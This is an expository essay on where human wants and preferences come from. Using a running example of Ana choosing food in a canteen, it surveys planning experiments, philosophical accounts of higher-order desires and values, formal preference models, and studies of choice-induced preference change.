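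What people have been told matters a great deal. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version without explaining it. In the first session of 300 trials, the volunteers' choices reflected whether the last one had paid and showed no clear sign of planning. By the third session only 10 of them were detectably planning. Planning increased strongly once the researchers explained how the task worked. (Here planners with mistaken beliefs fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did, which counts against misunderstanding as a general explanation.)

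Yet even in the first session, the volunteers had pressed the next key faster after a common transition than after a rare one (about 0.40 seconds versus 0.51). They had learned something about what usually followed each choice before they used it to choose. For a means to become wanted through planning, a person has to both learn what it leads to and use that knowledge when choosing. An explanation in words seems to help with the second step more than practice does.

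### From the taste of a cake to a plan

The experiments start with outcomes that already have value, such as food or money. The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an explanation of how an outcome first gets its value and then becomes a goal. His example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake that he tried once and has wanted ever since.

Before Byrnes first tried prinsesstårta, he already had a learned model of the world, with concepts of cakes, forks and himself eating. At the first bite, he suggests, signals from his tongue went both to the cortex, which holds the learned model, and to the brainstem, where inborn circuits responded to the taste by making him salivate, changing his heart rate and so on. Other circuits, which predict these reactions from whatever he is thinking, had predicted milder ones, and the brainstem's response corrected them. This attached the inborn response to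 his learned concept of eating prinsesstårta, so from then on the thought alone came with a prediction of strong reactions and with positive "valence", the property that makes a thought motivating.

Byrnes supposes that the brain keeps thoughts with positive valence and drops those with negative valence. Musing about cake is often followed by thinking of ways to get some, and then by a workable plan. All of these thoughts gain some valence through the same backward learning that can give value to Ana's walk, and the thoughts closer to actually eating gain more. Moving from a daydream to a plan therefore increases valence, so a person's thinking tends to go in that direction. But an attractive idea doesn't always lead to action. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes imagines being attracted by the idea of driving to the beach, which makes him think of sitting in traffic, and he doesn't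 go.

The same essay distinguishes finding something nice from being able to say that one wants it. "Being inside is nice" expresses an implicit desire, in which the thought of being indoors has positive valence. "I want to be inside" expresses an explicit desire, in which the positive valence belongs to thoughts about oneself, such as the thought of oneself going in. Ana could find the cake appealing before it occurs to her that she wants it.

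Bodily states can still interfere with a plan. Byrnes describes phoning a bakery while nauseous to order a cake for next week. He knows he will enjoy the cake by then, but ordering it feels unpleasant now, so he may have to rely on a different motive, such as liking to think of himself as someone with foresight.

A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the idea of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map, even though looking at the map is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since we can tell them apart, and that the brain learns early in life which of the two better predicts good outcomes. He later rewrote his account so that it doesn't specify what the signal is. The shift from daydreaming to planning would explain Ana's walk, but Byrnes says he has no especially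 rigorous model of that shift.

Other parts of the proposal have independent support. The devaluation experiments show that animals can connect an action with a specific outcome. Daw and colleagues scanned participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, tracked prediction errors. But the activity also reflected planning, so it does not clearly support a predictor that learns only from past reward. None of these experiments tests whether a single quantity determines which thoughts the brain keeps.

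### Adding up the features of a plan

Besides getting Ana cake, the walk tires her and may make her late to join her friends. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock asks how anyone could put a value on a whole plan, including its side effects.

His answer is that people store likings for features of situations and add them up. If 30 features can each be present or absent, they form more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). Nobody could store a ranking of them all, but about 30 numbers are enough if the values usually add. Exceptions need entries of their own. Ice cream is good, but much less good straight after a dill pickle, so that combination gets a separate value. (Whether this makes preferences less basic than likings is a further question.)

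To value a plan, a person imagines how it might go and picks out the features that matter to them. Pollock's example is making a sandwich when hungry. Going to the kitchen and preparing the food take some effort, while eating the sandwich tastes good and relieves hunger. The person adds up the value of these features for each possible outcome and averages the totals, weighted by probability. They ignore anything the plan would leave unchanged. They also have to evaluate plans together. If an errand would make this afternoon's visit to a friend too rushed to enjoy, it may be best to do the errand and skip the visit. As long as the person uses the same likings and probabilities throughout, each option gets a single value, so their preferences form an ordering.

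Likings can be mistaken. Pollock describes a woman who travels abroad for years and tells people that she likes it, without noticing that she never enjoys herself. He therefore thinks likings for features depend on something more basic, which he calls situation-liking: a feeling of how satisfactory one's present situation is. The value of a feature is the change it can be expected to make to this feeling, added up over time. The feeling can rest on a false belief, as it would if a machine made a physicist content by convincing him that he had found a unified theory. Pollock therefore counts how much a person would like their situation if they knew the truth.

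People don't feel their likings as numbers, so Pollock suggests that they judge value much as they judge length. We can see that one line is twice as long as another without measuring either, and we can tell that we like one thing much more than another. He thinks quick mental processes combine such judgements into something like an expected value. This is plausible, but his calculation requires that likings can be added, and being able to say "much more" doesn't show that they can. Pollock says that the details of a numerical scale remain to be worked out.

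Pollock also does not fully explain how people come to care about most things beyond bodily needs. Hunger, thirst and pain affect situation-liking without any beliefs. Conditioning then has to attach value to beliefs, which takes a long chain of associations for something as abstract as democracy. He calls this a rather crude mechanism and says it is unclear how it could produce some of the more complex social aspects of human motivation.

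A favourable valuation doesn't always produce a want, either. Pollock knows that he enjoys skiing whenever he goes, but knowing this doesn't make him want to go. He may still agree when a friend suggests it, because he doesn't want to disappoint the friend. He considers his lack of desire irrational. If he is right, his theory better explains how wants should follow from likings than how they actually do.

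### When a means becomes an end

Some people seem to keep wanting a means after it stops serving its original purpose. In the 1930s the psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy. His examples include a former sailor who still craves the sea and a miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard.

Stored values explain part of this. If cash has regularly come before good things, it can acquire a value that doesn't depend on any thought of what it will buy. Ana's stored value for the walk fell because each trip ended in disappointment. A miser who never spends may avoid such a correction. Under the rule that Kool and colleagues use, holding money today leads only to holding it tomorrow, which has the same stored value, so the prediction error is zero. (If the miser discounts for delay, the value gradually falls.)

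Under Pollock's conditioning, by contrast, the belief that one has money might come to improve situation-liking directly, so that having money feels good whether or not one ever spends it. A means can also turn out to have merits of its own. Ana might discover that she likes the walk to the lobby and keep taking it after the canteen starts accepting cards. She would then have a new reason for walking, and her old want may not have survived.

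To show that a means has become an end, we would have to remove everything it leads to and see whether the person still wants it. This is difficult with money because it has so many uses. Even if the cake is stale, Ana still has a reason to want cash if she can buy soup with it. A better test would use withdrawn banknotes that no bank will exchange and no collector will buy. If Ana knew this and still tried to get more of them, habit could explain it if she was only repeating an old routine. The evidence would be stronger if she learned a new way to get them, or gave up something else she valued for them, and kept doing so long after she had seen that the notes brought her nothing else. We would also have to rule out other motives, such as a vague hope that the notes will be valid again one day.

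The animal experiments don't meet this standard. A rat that keeps pressing after the reward is devalued may be pressing out of habit, not because it wants to press for its own sake. The salt lever partly lost its appeal once the rats' sodium had recovered, so its appeal still depended on what it predicted. A person's report is also weak evidence, because someone who says she likes money for its own sake may only have noticed that she never spends it.

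## How values and reasons change what a person wants

Ana can want the cake and wish that she didn't. Her hunger and planning explain how she comes to want things, but neither requires her to ask whether those things are worth wanting. If she does ask, she might endorse wanting the cake, try to stop wanting it, or keep wanting it but eat something else.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains this kind of self-assessment in terms of desires about desires, in a 1971 essay that Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat the cake. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire.

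Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave their drug. The doctor wants to feel the craving but not to act on it, and he may currently have no desire for the drug. By contrast, another man wants to concentrate on his work and also wants that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition, and the man can have it only if he already wants to concentrate. Frankfurt's account therefore explains which of Ana's existing wants she sides with, but not how she might come to want something new.

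People don't always act on the desire they want to act on. Frankfurt compares two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible and who may both also want to abstain. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to prevail, yet he takes the drug every time. The other has no preference about which of his desires prevails. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to animals and very young children. This addict may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who acts on that craving.

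Second-order volitions do not have to be based on values. Frankfurt allows that people can form them capriciously, so they count as evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes between desiring something and judging it worth having. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value at all in injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they value it. Ana may see some value in the taste of the cake, judge the salad better overall, and still desire the cake more.

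Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, set out as those of a good and defensible life. He admits that the idea that most people have a worked-out set is something of a fiction. We can't tell whether a want expresses a value from its object alone, because someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant, or because she wants to be well nourished. We can't tell from evaluative language either. A person who grew up believing that divorce is wicked may still feel a strong aversion to it after she no longer sees any justification for staying married.

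Ana's values and beliefs together lead her to a judgement about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls the considerations behind such judgements her valuational system, and he calls the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that Ana valued health if it never influenced what she did.

People can also value having an appetite and satisfying it. This is why, Watson suggests, most of us would be uneasy about a future in which tasteless capsules fed us and removed our hunger. A desire can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. Ana might sincerely think the cake is the best choice when she is standing at the counter, although she thought otherwise before she came in and will again after lunch.

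### Whether a higher-order desire has any special authority

Suppose Ana wants the salad and the cake, and wants her desire for the salad to prevail. Watson objects that she now has three desires, and it is unclear why the third should count as her own view any more than her craving for cake does. She might be as indifferent to this second-order desire as the wanton is to his cravings. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too.

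Frankfurt anticipated this regress. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go any further. If the commitment itself gives the desire its standing, the higher-order desires add little. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. Ana, for example, first asks what is most worth eating, and once she has settled on the salad, she has a reason to want her desire for it to prevail.

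Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt later conceded his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Frankfurt II* describe his revised view, that identifying with a desire is a decision that resembles finishing a sum. Someone who has checked her addition isn't being arbitrary when she stops, if she is confident that checking again would give the same result. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains that Frankfurt also came to require that the person be satisfied with the higher-order desire. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that satisfaction may merely happen to a person, so we also need to know how she came to be satisfied.

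Comparing Ana's review of her desires to checking a sum explains why she can stop checking, but a sum has a correct answer. If her review has one too, it presumably depends on whether the things she desires are worth having. That brings Frankfurt's account close to Watson's, which is also incomplete. According to the MIT notes, Watson later conceded that a person may freely do what she doesn't value most. Ana could judge the salad better but take the cake without compulsion and feel entirely comfortable about it.

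Watson's account is better at explaining where wants come from. He points out that people often come to value options they had not previously desired. Ana may never have wanted salad before, but today she may judge that it is the best thing on the counter and come to want it for that reason.

### When health becomes salient

Franz Dietrich and Christian List provide a formal model of how preferences can change when a person considers different aspects of her options. In *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010), each option has or lacks certain properties, such as being sweet. The agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that are motivationally salient, meaning those she focuses on when she forms her preferences. She also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. If M(x) stands for the salient properties that option x has,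 then

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

Suppose Ana's cake is sweet but unhealthy, her salad is healthy but not sweet, and the creamy, salty soup is neither. Her weighing relation ranks {healthy} above {sweet}, and {sweet} above having neither property.

| Salient properties | Cake has | Salad has | Soup has | Ana's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sweet | None | None | Cake ≻ salad ~ soup |
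| Sweet, healthy | Sweet | Healthy | None | Salad ≻ cake ≻ soup |

When Ana walks in hungry, she considers only sweetness and prefers the cake. She then remembers her plan to stay healthy and prefers the salad, although the way she weighs sweetness against health hasn't changed.

The table also illustrates the model's two axioms. First, an agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties, which is why Ana initially has no preference between salad and soup. Second, making another property salient doesn't change an agent's preference between two options that both lack it. Neither the cake nor the soup is healthy, so Ana prefers the cake in both rows. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences across motivational states come from a single weighing relation exactly when both axioms hold. The proof requires that, whenever two motivational states are possible, the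 state containing only their shared properties is also possible.

They do not generally assume the stronger axiom that making a property salient also leaves a preference unchanged when both options have that property. Pollock gives an example of why not, in which someone might normally prefer ice cream to crackers, but prefer the crackers once she considers that she would be eating either one after a dill pickle.

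The model could explain any change in preference if we were free to say that a property had become salient each time. Dietrich and List therefore propose linking motivational states to observable contexts, such as the way someone presents a choice. Partial assumptions can also have testable consequences. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort her options into at most 2³ = 8 levels.

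The model does not cover what makes health salient to Ana, which could be her values or a poster by the till. The weighing relation doesn't have to express a value either. Dietrich and List allow us to read it as judgements about what is better, or merely as dispositions to prefer some things to others. Because the relation stays fixed, the model can't represent Ana switching from caring more about sweetness to caring more about health when she already had both in mind.

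### How dieters' brains responded to taste and health

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) studied how a food's healthiness affects how much people value it in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*. They scanned the brains of 37 self-described dieters. Each person first rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The researchers then chose a reference food that the person had rated as neutral on both, and asked whether they would rather eat each of the other foods. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". The researchers picked one of these choices at random and carried it out.

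The researchers divided the participants by these choices. The 19 self-controllers considered both taste and health, and turned down most foods they liked but thought were unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone, although they had just rated the same foods for health.

In both groups, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which earlier studies had linked to valuation, was more active for foods that a participant more strongly preferred to the reference food. Its activity reflected both health and taste among the self-controllers, but only taste among the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) was more active in both groups when people controlled themselves than when they failed to. Its activity did not track the health ratings, so it didn't seem to represent a competing valuation based on health. Hare, Camerer and Rangel concluded that the DLPFC adjusts a single valuation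 in the vmPFC.

Part of this result is unsurprising because the researchers had sorted people by whether health affected their choices, so a brain signal that tracks choices should reflect health in one group and not in the other. The evidence that the DLPFC adjusts the valuation is indirect. The researchers found that the two regions were functionally connected during the task only through a third region, and correlations like these can't establish which region influences which.

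A follow-up by Hare, Malmaud and Rangel, *Focusing Attention on the Health Aspects of Foods Changes Value Signals*, provides better evidence of cause because it controlled what people attended to. Non-dieters saw cues that directed their attention to the healthiness of foods. The cues changed the value signals in the vmPFC, and people made healthier choices. Such cues are the kind of observable context that Dietrich and List's model requires.

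A single valuation may not fully explain how people choose, though. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* reports on a 2012 experiment by Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues, which found signs of conflict between the two regions that had not appeared in the dieters. The researchers speculate that dieters are more used to controlling themselves, so their brains no longer show the conflict. The two experiments studied different people, so comparing them can't show that practice made the difference. Testing that would require following the same people as they learned to diet.

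### Whether values alter wants or override them

If Ana takes the salad, her values may have made the cake less attractive to her, or she may find the cake as attractive as ever but want the salad more. Greenspan, discussing Frankfurt, draws a related distinction between wanting not to act on a desire and wanting not to have it. Someone who only wants not to act on a desire can be satisfied with overriding it. Overriding his desires would not satisfy the man in another of Watson's examples, who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and that he would lose nothing if they disappeared.

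Some imaging results suggest that values can alter wants. Among the self-controllers, people with more DLPFC activity during self-control showed a weaker vmPFC response to foods they liked but considered unhealthy. But that response tracks how much a person prefers a food overall, and the participants had rated these foods as tasty. So their overall preference for a food could have changed while their craving stayed the same. To separate the two, researchers could measure cravings directly, including when the person has no decision to make.

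How far a value can change a want may depend on how the want arose. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between motivated desires, which people have because they recognise reasons for them, and unmotivated desires, which they just find themselves with. If Ana wants the salad only because it is healthy, and then learns that it isn't, she should stop wanting it. Her craving for cake did not come from a judgement, and unmotivated desires generally don't respond to reasons in this way. Values can therefore easily give people new wants, but these will often have to compete with the wants they already have.

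It is less clear whether a value can create a new want on its own. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends the view, inspired by David Hume, that reasoning can change what a person desires only if one of its premises is itself a desire. For example, Ana might want to be healthy, believe that salad is healthy, and so come to want the salad. On Watson's view, judging something good is already a way of being motivated to pursue it. Sinhababu (2009) writes, in Hume's terms, that reason would be the master of the passions and not their slave if reasoning could change desires without any prior desire.

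A good test of the Humean theory would be someone who had no desire that health would help satisfy, became convinced that health was worth having, and then began to want it. A Humean can reply that this person must already have wanted to live well, or to do whatever was worth doing. But that reply only protects the theory unless there is independent evidence of the earlier desire, such as what the person did or felt before.

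### Deciding to want something

Suppose Ana judges that it would be better to want the salad, and someone offers her a hundred pounds to want it for its own sake for the next minute. She now has an excellent reason to want to want it, and she can decide to order it, but it seems unlikely that she could make herself want it just by deciding to.

Elijah Millgram uses this point to argue against instrumentalism, the view that desires give us reasons without needing support from any other fact. Shemmer (2020) explains in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* that Millgram compares desires with beliefs. Beliefs support further beliefs, and desires support conclusions about what we have reason to do. The comparison suggests why neither could provide this support if we could adopt or drop them at will. Suppose the queue for salad is long. Ana's desire for salad should give her a reason to wait,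 but if she could drop the desire whenever it became inconvenient, it would hardly commit her to waiting. If basic desires need no support from reasons, it is hard to see why she couldn't adopt or drop them at will.

An instrumentalist can reply that Ana can't switch off her hunger either, and that this is because of the state of her body, not because her hunger rests on good reasons. A desire can be outside our control because of what causes it, so the fact that people can't desire things at will doesn't show that every desire needs a justification.

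People can still influence their wants indirectly. Ana could eat salad for a month and avoid the cake counter, though she might end up disliking salad more than ever. Frankfurt describes an addict so pleased with his addiction that he would try to revive the craving if it faded. Watson compares cultivating an appetite to jumping out of an aeroplane, because the appetite can persist even if the person no longer values it.

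Millgram proposes instead that people learn what to want from experience. New situations often make their existing aims useless, so they need a way to acquire better ones. In his work on pleasure, Millgram describes a process very much like induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion. If Ana feels alert and cheerful on several afternoons after eating salad, she might conclude that it is worth having again. On this account, she can't choose what she will learn when she decides to try the salad.

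### Whether all preference change is change in belief

If Ana's wants were beliefs about what is good, any change in them would be a change in belief. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a precise version of this idea conflicts with decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports. Suppose that how much Ana wants to eat the salad always equals the probability she assigns to eating it being good. In the theory Lewis uses, the value of eating the salad is an average over the ways in which she might eat it. Learning that she will eat it doesn't change that average, so it can't change the probability that eating it is good either. The propositions "I will eat the salad" and "it would be good if I did" must therefore be independent.

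Suppose the propositions that eating the salad is good and that Ana will eat it are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The four combinations of true and false then each have a probability of one quarter. If Ana learns that at least one of the propositions is true, three combinations remain, each with a probability of one third. The probability that eating the salad is good has risen to two thirds, but if she then learned that she would eat it, that probability would fall to one half. The propositions are no longer independent, so the supposed equality can't hold after everything she might learn. Other philosophers have responded by formulating the idea differently, or by questioning whether the theory's measure of value captures goodness at all. Lewis's argument does not rule out the looser claim that people tend to want what they believe to be good.

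Economists more often explain a change in preference by a change in beliefs about facts. Say a good afternoon is worth 10 to Ana, a sluggish one is worth 4, and the taste of cake adds 3 to either. The salad always gives her a good afternoon, so it is worth 10. If she thinks the cake has a 20 per cent chance of making her sluggish, it is worth 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 7 = 11.8, and she prefers it to the salad. If she learns that the chance is 70 per cent, the cake is worth only 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 7 = 8.8, and she prefers the salad. Her preference between the dishes has changed even though she still ranks the possible outcomes the same way. A fundamental preference change would be a change in how she ranks fully described outcomes.

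Dietrich and List doubt that new information can explain every change in preference. It changes the probabilities of outcomes that a person already considered possible, so it can't explain why someone starts to care about an outcome that had never occurred to her. It also doesn't easily explain the effect of the attention cues, since reminding someone to consider how healthy a food is presumably tells them little they didn't already know about it.

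In Dietrich and List's clearest example, a man fighting an addiction to alcohol stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine there. Outside, he would rather go in and stay sober than go in and drink, but he expects to choose the reverse once inside. Describing the outcomes more fully doesn't remove the reversal, because he is comparing the same two complete courses of events each time.

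If the man still judges, with the glass in his hand, that it would be better to stay sober, then a defender of stable preferences can rightly say that he would be drinking against his preference, as someone with weak self-control might. But Watson's point about desires distorting judgement suggests that, while the craving lasts, the man might sincerely judge that drinking is better, everything considered. His preference would then have changed although he had learned nothing new.

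## How people infer what they want from what they have done

Suppose again that Ana has spent a year taking the soup only because it is nearest the till. When a colleague asks what she likes at the canteen, she thinks back over the year and answers that she must like the soup. A week later the canteen moves the soup to the far end of the room, and she walks past the salad to get it.

Ana acted, inferred what she wanted from her actions, and then treated that want as a reason to act. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people's actions can change what they like. It is much less certain that people then pursue the inferred want in new ways, as Ana did when she crossed the room.

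### Learning what one likes by observing oneself

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation of this kind, self-perception theory. He argued that when people's feelings about something are weak or ambiguous, they work out their attitude much as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done and asking what attitude would explain it. Ana's hunger makes the cake so appealing that she doesn't need to consider her past behavior, but her feelings about soup are faint, so her past behavior matters more.

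An outsider who knew about the till would not conclude much about whether Ana likes soup from the fact that she had it for a year. Ana once knew about the till too, but if she has forgotten why she started having soup, she may wrongly infer that it was because she liked it.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) describes self-perception as a way people learn their preferences better, which suggests that the preferences are already there. A mistaken inference could also create a preference that wasn't there before. In Ana's case it would be hard to tell which had happened, because after a year of soup she may really have come to like it.

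### Adopting the goals of an imagined agent

Bem's theory is about what people come to believe about themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests that people also derive many of their values from their past behaviour. He hypothesises that a person treats that behaviour as if a single coherent agent had produced it, infers what that agent was trying to do, and adopts that as a goal, which they then pursue more deliberately than before. The agent can be fictitious because the behaviour may have come from reflexes, habits and accidents with no common purpose.

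He presents this as an idea that needs testing, and says even "hypothesis" may be too presumptuous a word for it. The idea is appealing partly because it would explain how people acquire goals that evolution could hardly have built in. A newborn has no concept of death, so it can't have an inborn desire to avoid dying. But people avoid pain, injury, illness, being trapped and being alone, and death resembles an extreme version of all of these. Someone who explained this avoidance by supposing that they wanted to stay alive might then start to want that. The new goal would change their behaviour, which would give them more to interpret later.

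Benson-Tilsen also gives more ordinary examples. Someone who helps a neighbour may take the help as evidence that they care, and go on to care more. People are more willing to put a big, ugly sign in their front yard if they have already agreed to a small one with a similar message. People keep investing in a project because they have already put a lot into it, which they may take as evidence that the project is worthwhile. He suggests that people who pursue money for its own sake may have started because money was useful, noticed how much effort they put into getting it, and concluded that money was their goal.

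Any stretch of behaviour fits many goals. Someone who eats soup for a year may like soup, but may also want to save time or dislike walking. Benson-Tilsen raises this problem himself, using the fear of snakes as an example. Infants pay special attention to snakes without being clearly afraid of them, and might later interpret that attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But they could equally conclude that snakes are good to eat. They also pay special attention to human faces, and few of them grow up to fear faces. He leaves open how people choose one interpretation over the others, so the hypothesis can still be made to fit almost any goal after the fact.

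Doing something good can also make people feel free to do something that conflicts with it, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Benson-Tilsen mentions that this complicates the example of the signs.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Benson-Tilsen allows several rival explanations. People may act as though they hold a value in order to impress others, in which case they would often stop when nobody is watching. If they have adopted the value as a goal, they would mostly keep acting on it in private.

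People may also be imitating someone. If Ana orders soup only because her friends do, she has no reason to look for it anywhere else, whereas someone who has adopted a goal should find new ways of pursuing it. Imitation and goal adoption can combine, as when an apprentice copies a craft for years and then adopts it as a goal of their own.

People may instead have a simple inborn rule to carry on with whatever they have started, which would explain why sunk costs influence them without any inference about goals. Benson-Tilsen replies that evolution might have produced this rule because it has much the same effect as adopting a goal, so both descriptions could be true. This may be right, but it makes the inference hypothesis harder to refute, because evidence for the simpler rule would no longer count against it.

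The person may also have had the goal all along and just now put it into words. Ana may keep glancing at the salad, wonder whether salad matters to her, and decide to try it. She might be inventing a goal to explain her glances or discovering one that caused them.

If someone pursued a complicated goal without having done anything like it before or seen anyone else do it, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. If many important goals were like this, inference from past behaviour could explain only a small part of what people want. A more direct test would be to change only what people believe they have done. If their later choices stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they infer their goals from their past behaviour.

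### Choosing between a toaster and a radio

Psychologists had studied the effects of choice for decades before Benson-Tilsen wrote, mostly with a different theory in mind. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) asked 225 students to rate eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, he let most of them choose between two articles he had picked out. Each watched him box up the one she chose and put it with her belongings, then rated all eight again.

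Students who chose between two articles they had rated similarly, and who read no further information about them, later rated the chosen article 0.26 points higher and the rejected one 0.66 points lower, a total shift of 0.92 points. When the initial ratings were two or three points apart, the total shift was 0.62, though the difference between these groups was not statistically reliable. These figures are corrected for regression, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the average. Another group received an article as a gift, without choosing, and their rating of it did not change, so owning an article was not enough to make it more desirable.

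Brehm was testing the theory of cognitive dissonance, which his adviser Leon Festinger had developed. A student who takes the toaster gives up whatever was good about the radio and accepts whatever is bad about the toaster. This conflicts with her choice, and she can reduce the conflict by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. Bem's theory makes the same prediction without assuming any conflict, since the student may notice that she took the toaster and infer that she likes it more. Both theories are flexible enough that it has been hard to find an experiment for which they clearly predict different results.

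### How ratings can spread when nobody's preference changes

Chen and Risen (2010) objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's method can show a change in preference where there is none. People's ratings are imperfect measures of what they like, and their choices give further information about what they like. If researchers sort the ratings by what each person chose, the chosen item's rating will therefore tend to go up even if people's preferences have not changed.

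Suppose 50 people like soup at 6 out of 10 and salad at 4, and another 50 like them the reverse, but all 100 answer a little carelessly and rate both dishes 5. Each person then chooses the dish they like more. When they rate the dishes again, this time accurately, everyone gives the chosen dish 6 and the rejected dish 4. The gap between the two ratings has grown from 0 to 2 points, although nobody's liking has changed. If the researchers had ignored the choices and averaged each dish's ratings over all 100 people, both dishes would still be at 5.

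Chen and Risen give another example, based on a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and monkeys. Say a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally but has some slight ordering of them. There are six possible orderings. If she chooses the apple over the banana, three remain:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry ranks above the banana in two of the three orderings that fit the child's first choice. If all six orderings were equally likely at the start, a child who rejected the banana and is then offered the banana or the cherry should take the banana a third of the time. Children in the experiment took the item they had rejected 37 per cent of the time, which is close to what unchanging preferences would produce. Egan and colleagues had compared this figure with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting something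 made children like it less.

The objection applies to Brehm's study too, because he left out 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower. The students who remained were more likely than average to have a real preference for the article they had rated higher. Brehm had already argued that leaving out the 48 could not explain his result, because their ratings, if anything, had also moved in favour of what they chose. But Chen and Risen would expect this from students whose first ratings were inaccurate.

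Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the method always produces a positive spread on average, given a few modest assumptions about ratings and choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that this is false by constructing a model that meets the assumptions but can produce a negative spread. They did prove the claim for items with identical first ratings, as in the soup and salad example. They still consider Brehm's method flawed because it can report a change when there is none. But they argue that decades of consistently positive results remain informative, since the flaw does not guarantee a positive result.

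### Experiments that separate choosing from what a choice reveals

To measure how much of the spread comes from information alone, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, then ranked all the prints again. The other half made this choice after the second ranking, so it could not have affected either ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

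Each student in that experiment made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the prints, so perhaps no single choice mattered much. Chen and Risen ran it again with 100 students who believed they would definitely receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. About half of the apparent change remained after the correction, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

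Other designs avoid the problem by having the experimenters determine the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after making what they believed was a blind choice. The experimenters had fixed the outcome, so existing preferences could not have guided it. Participants' ratings still changed, but not when a computer openly made the decision. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe another method, in which the experimenters pick two items at random and offer one against an unattractive alternative and the other against a very attractive one. People nearly always choose the first item and reject the second, and their ratings of the two items still move apart.

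Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had corrected for the artifact, with 2,191 participants. The average effect of choice on preferences was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). If two groups with normally distributed scores differed by that much, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 61 per cent of the time. They found no sign that unpublished studies with no effect explained the result.

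Choosing probably changes preferences by a modest amount on average, but it may not do so everywhere. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered online experiment, found no effect of merely choosing on decisions about risk when participants had money at stake. One explanation is that people can evaluate a gamble from its stated prizes and odds, without consulting their past choices, but find it harder to say exactly why they like a print or a holiday destination. That would fit Bem's restriction to weak or ambiguous feelings, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to establish it.

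### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness come closer to changing what people believe they have done. A researcher shows someone photographs of two faces and asks which is more attractive. Using sleight of hand, the researcher then hands over the photograph the person rejected and asks why they chose it. People often fail to notice the swap and explain their supposed choice without hesitation. Some mention features that only the rejected face has.

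These participants might just be trying to give a sensible answer to an odd question. But in a later experiment, participants chose between the same pairs a second time, and their choices and ratings shifted towards the faces they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen. The artifact that Chen and Risen identified can't easily explain this. A participant's real choice is evidence that they preferred the other face, so they should be more likely to pick that one again. Some people would change their minds without a swap, so the experimenters compared these choices with ones where they had returned the photograph the participant actually chose.

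This result supports the idea that people infer what they like from their past choices, or from what they believe they chose. But the participants also held the swapped photograph, looked at it and thought of good things to say about it, and any of these might instead have made the face more attractive to them.

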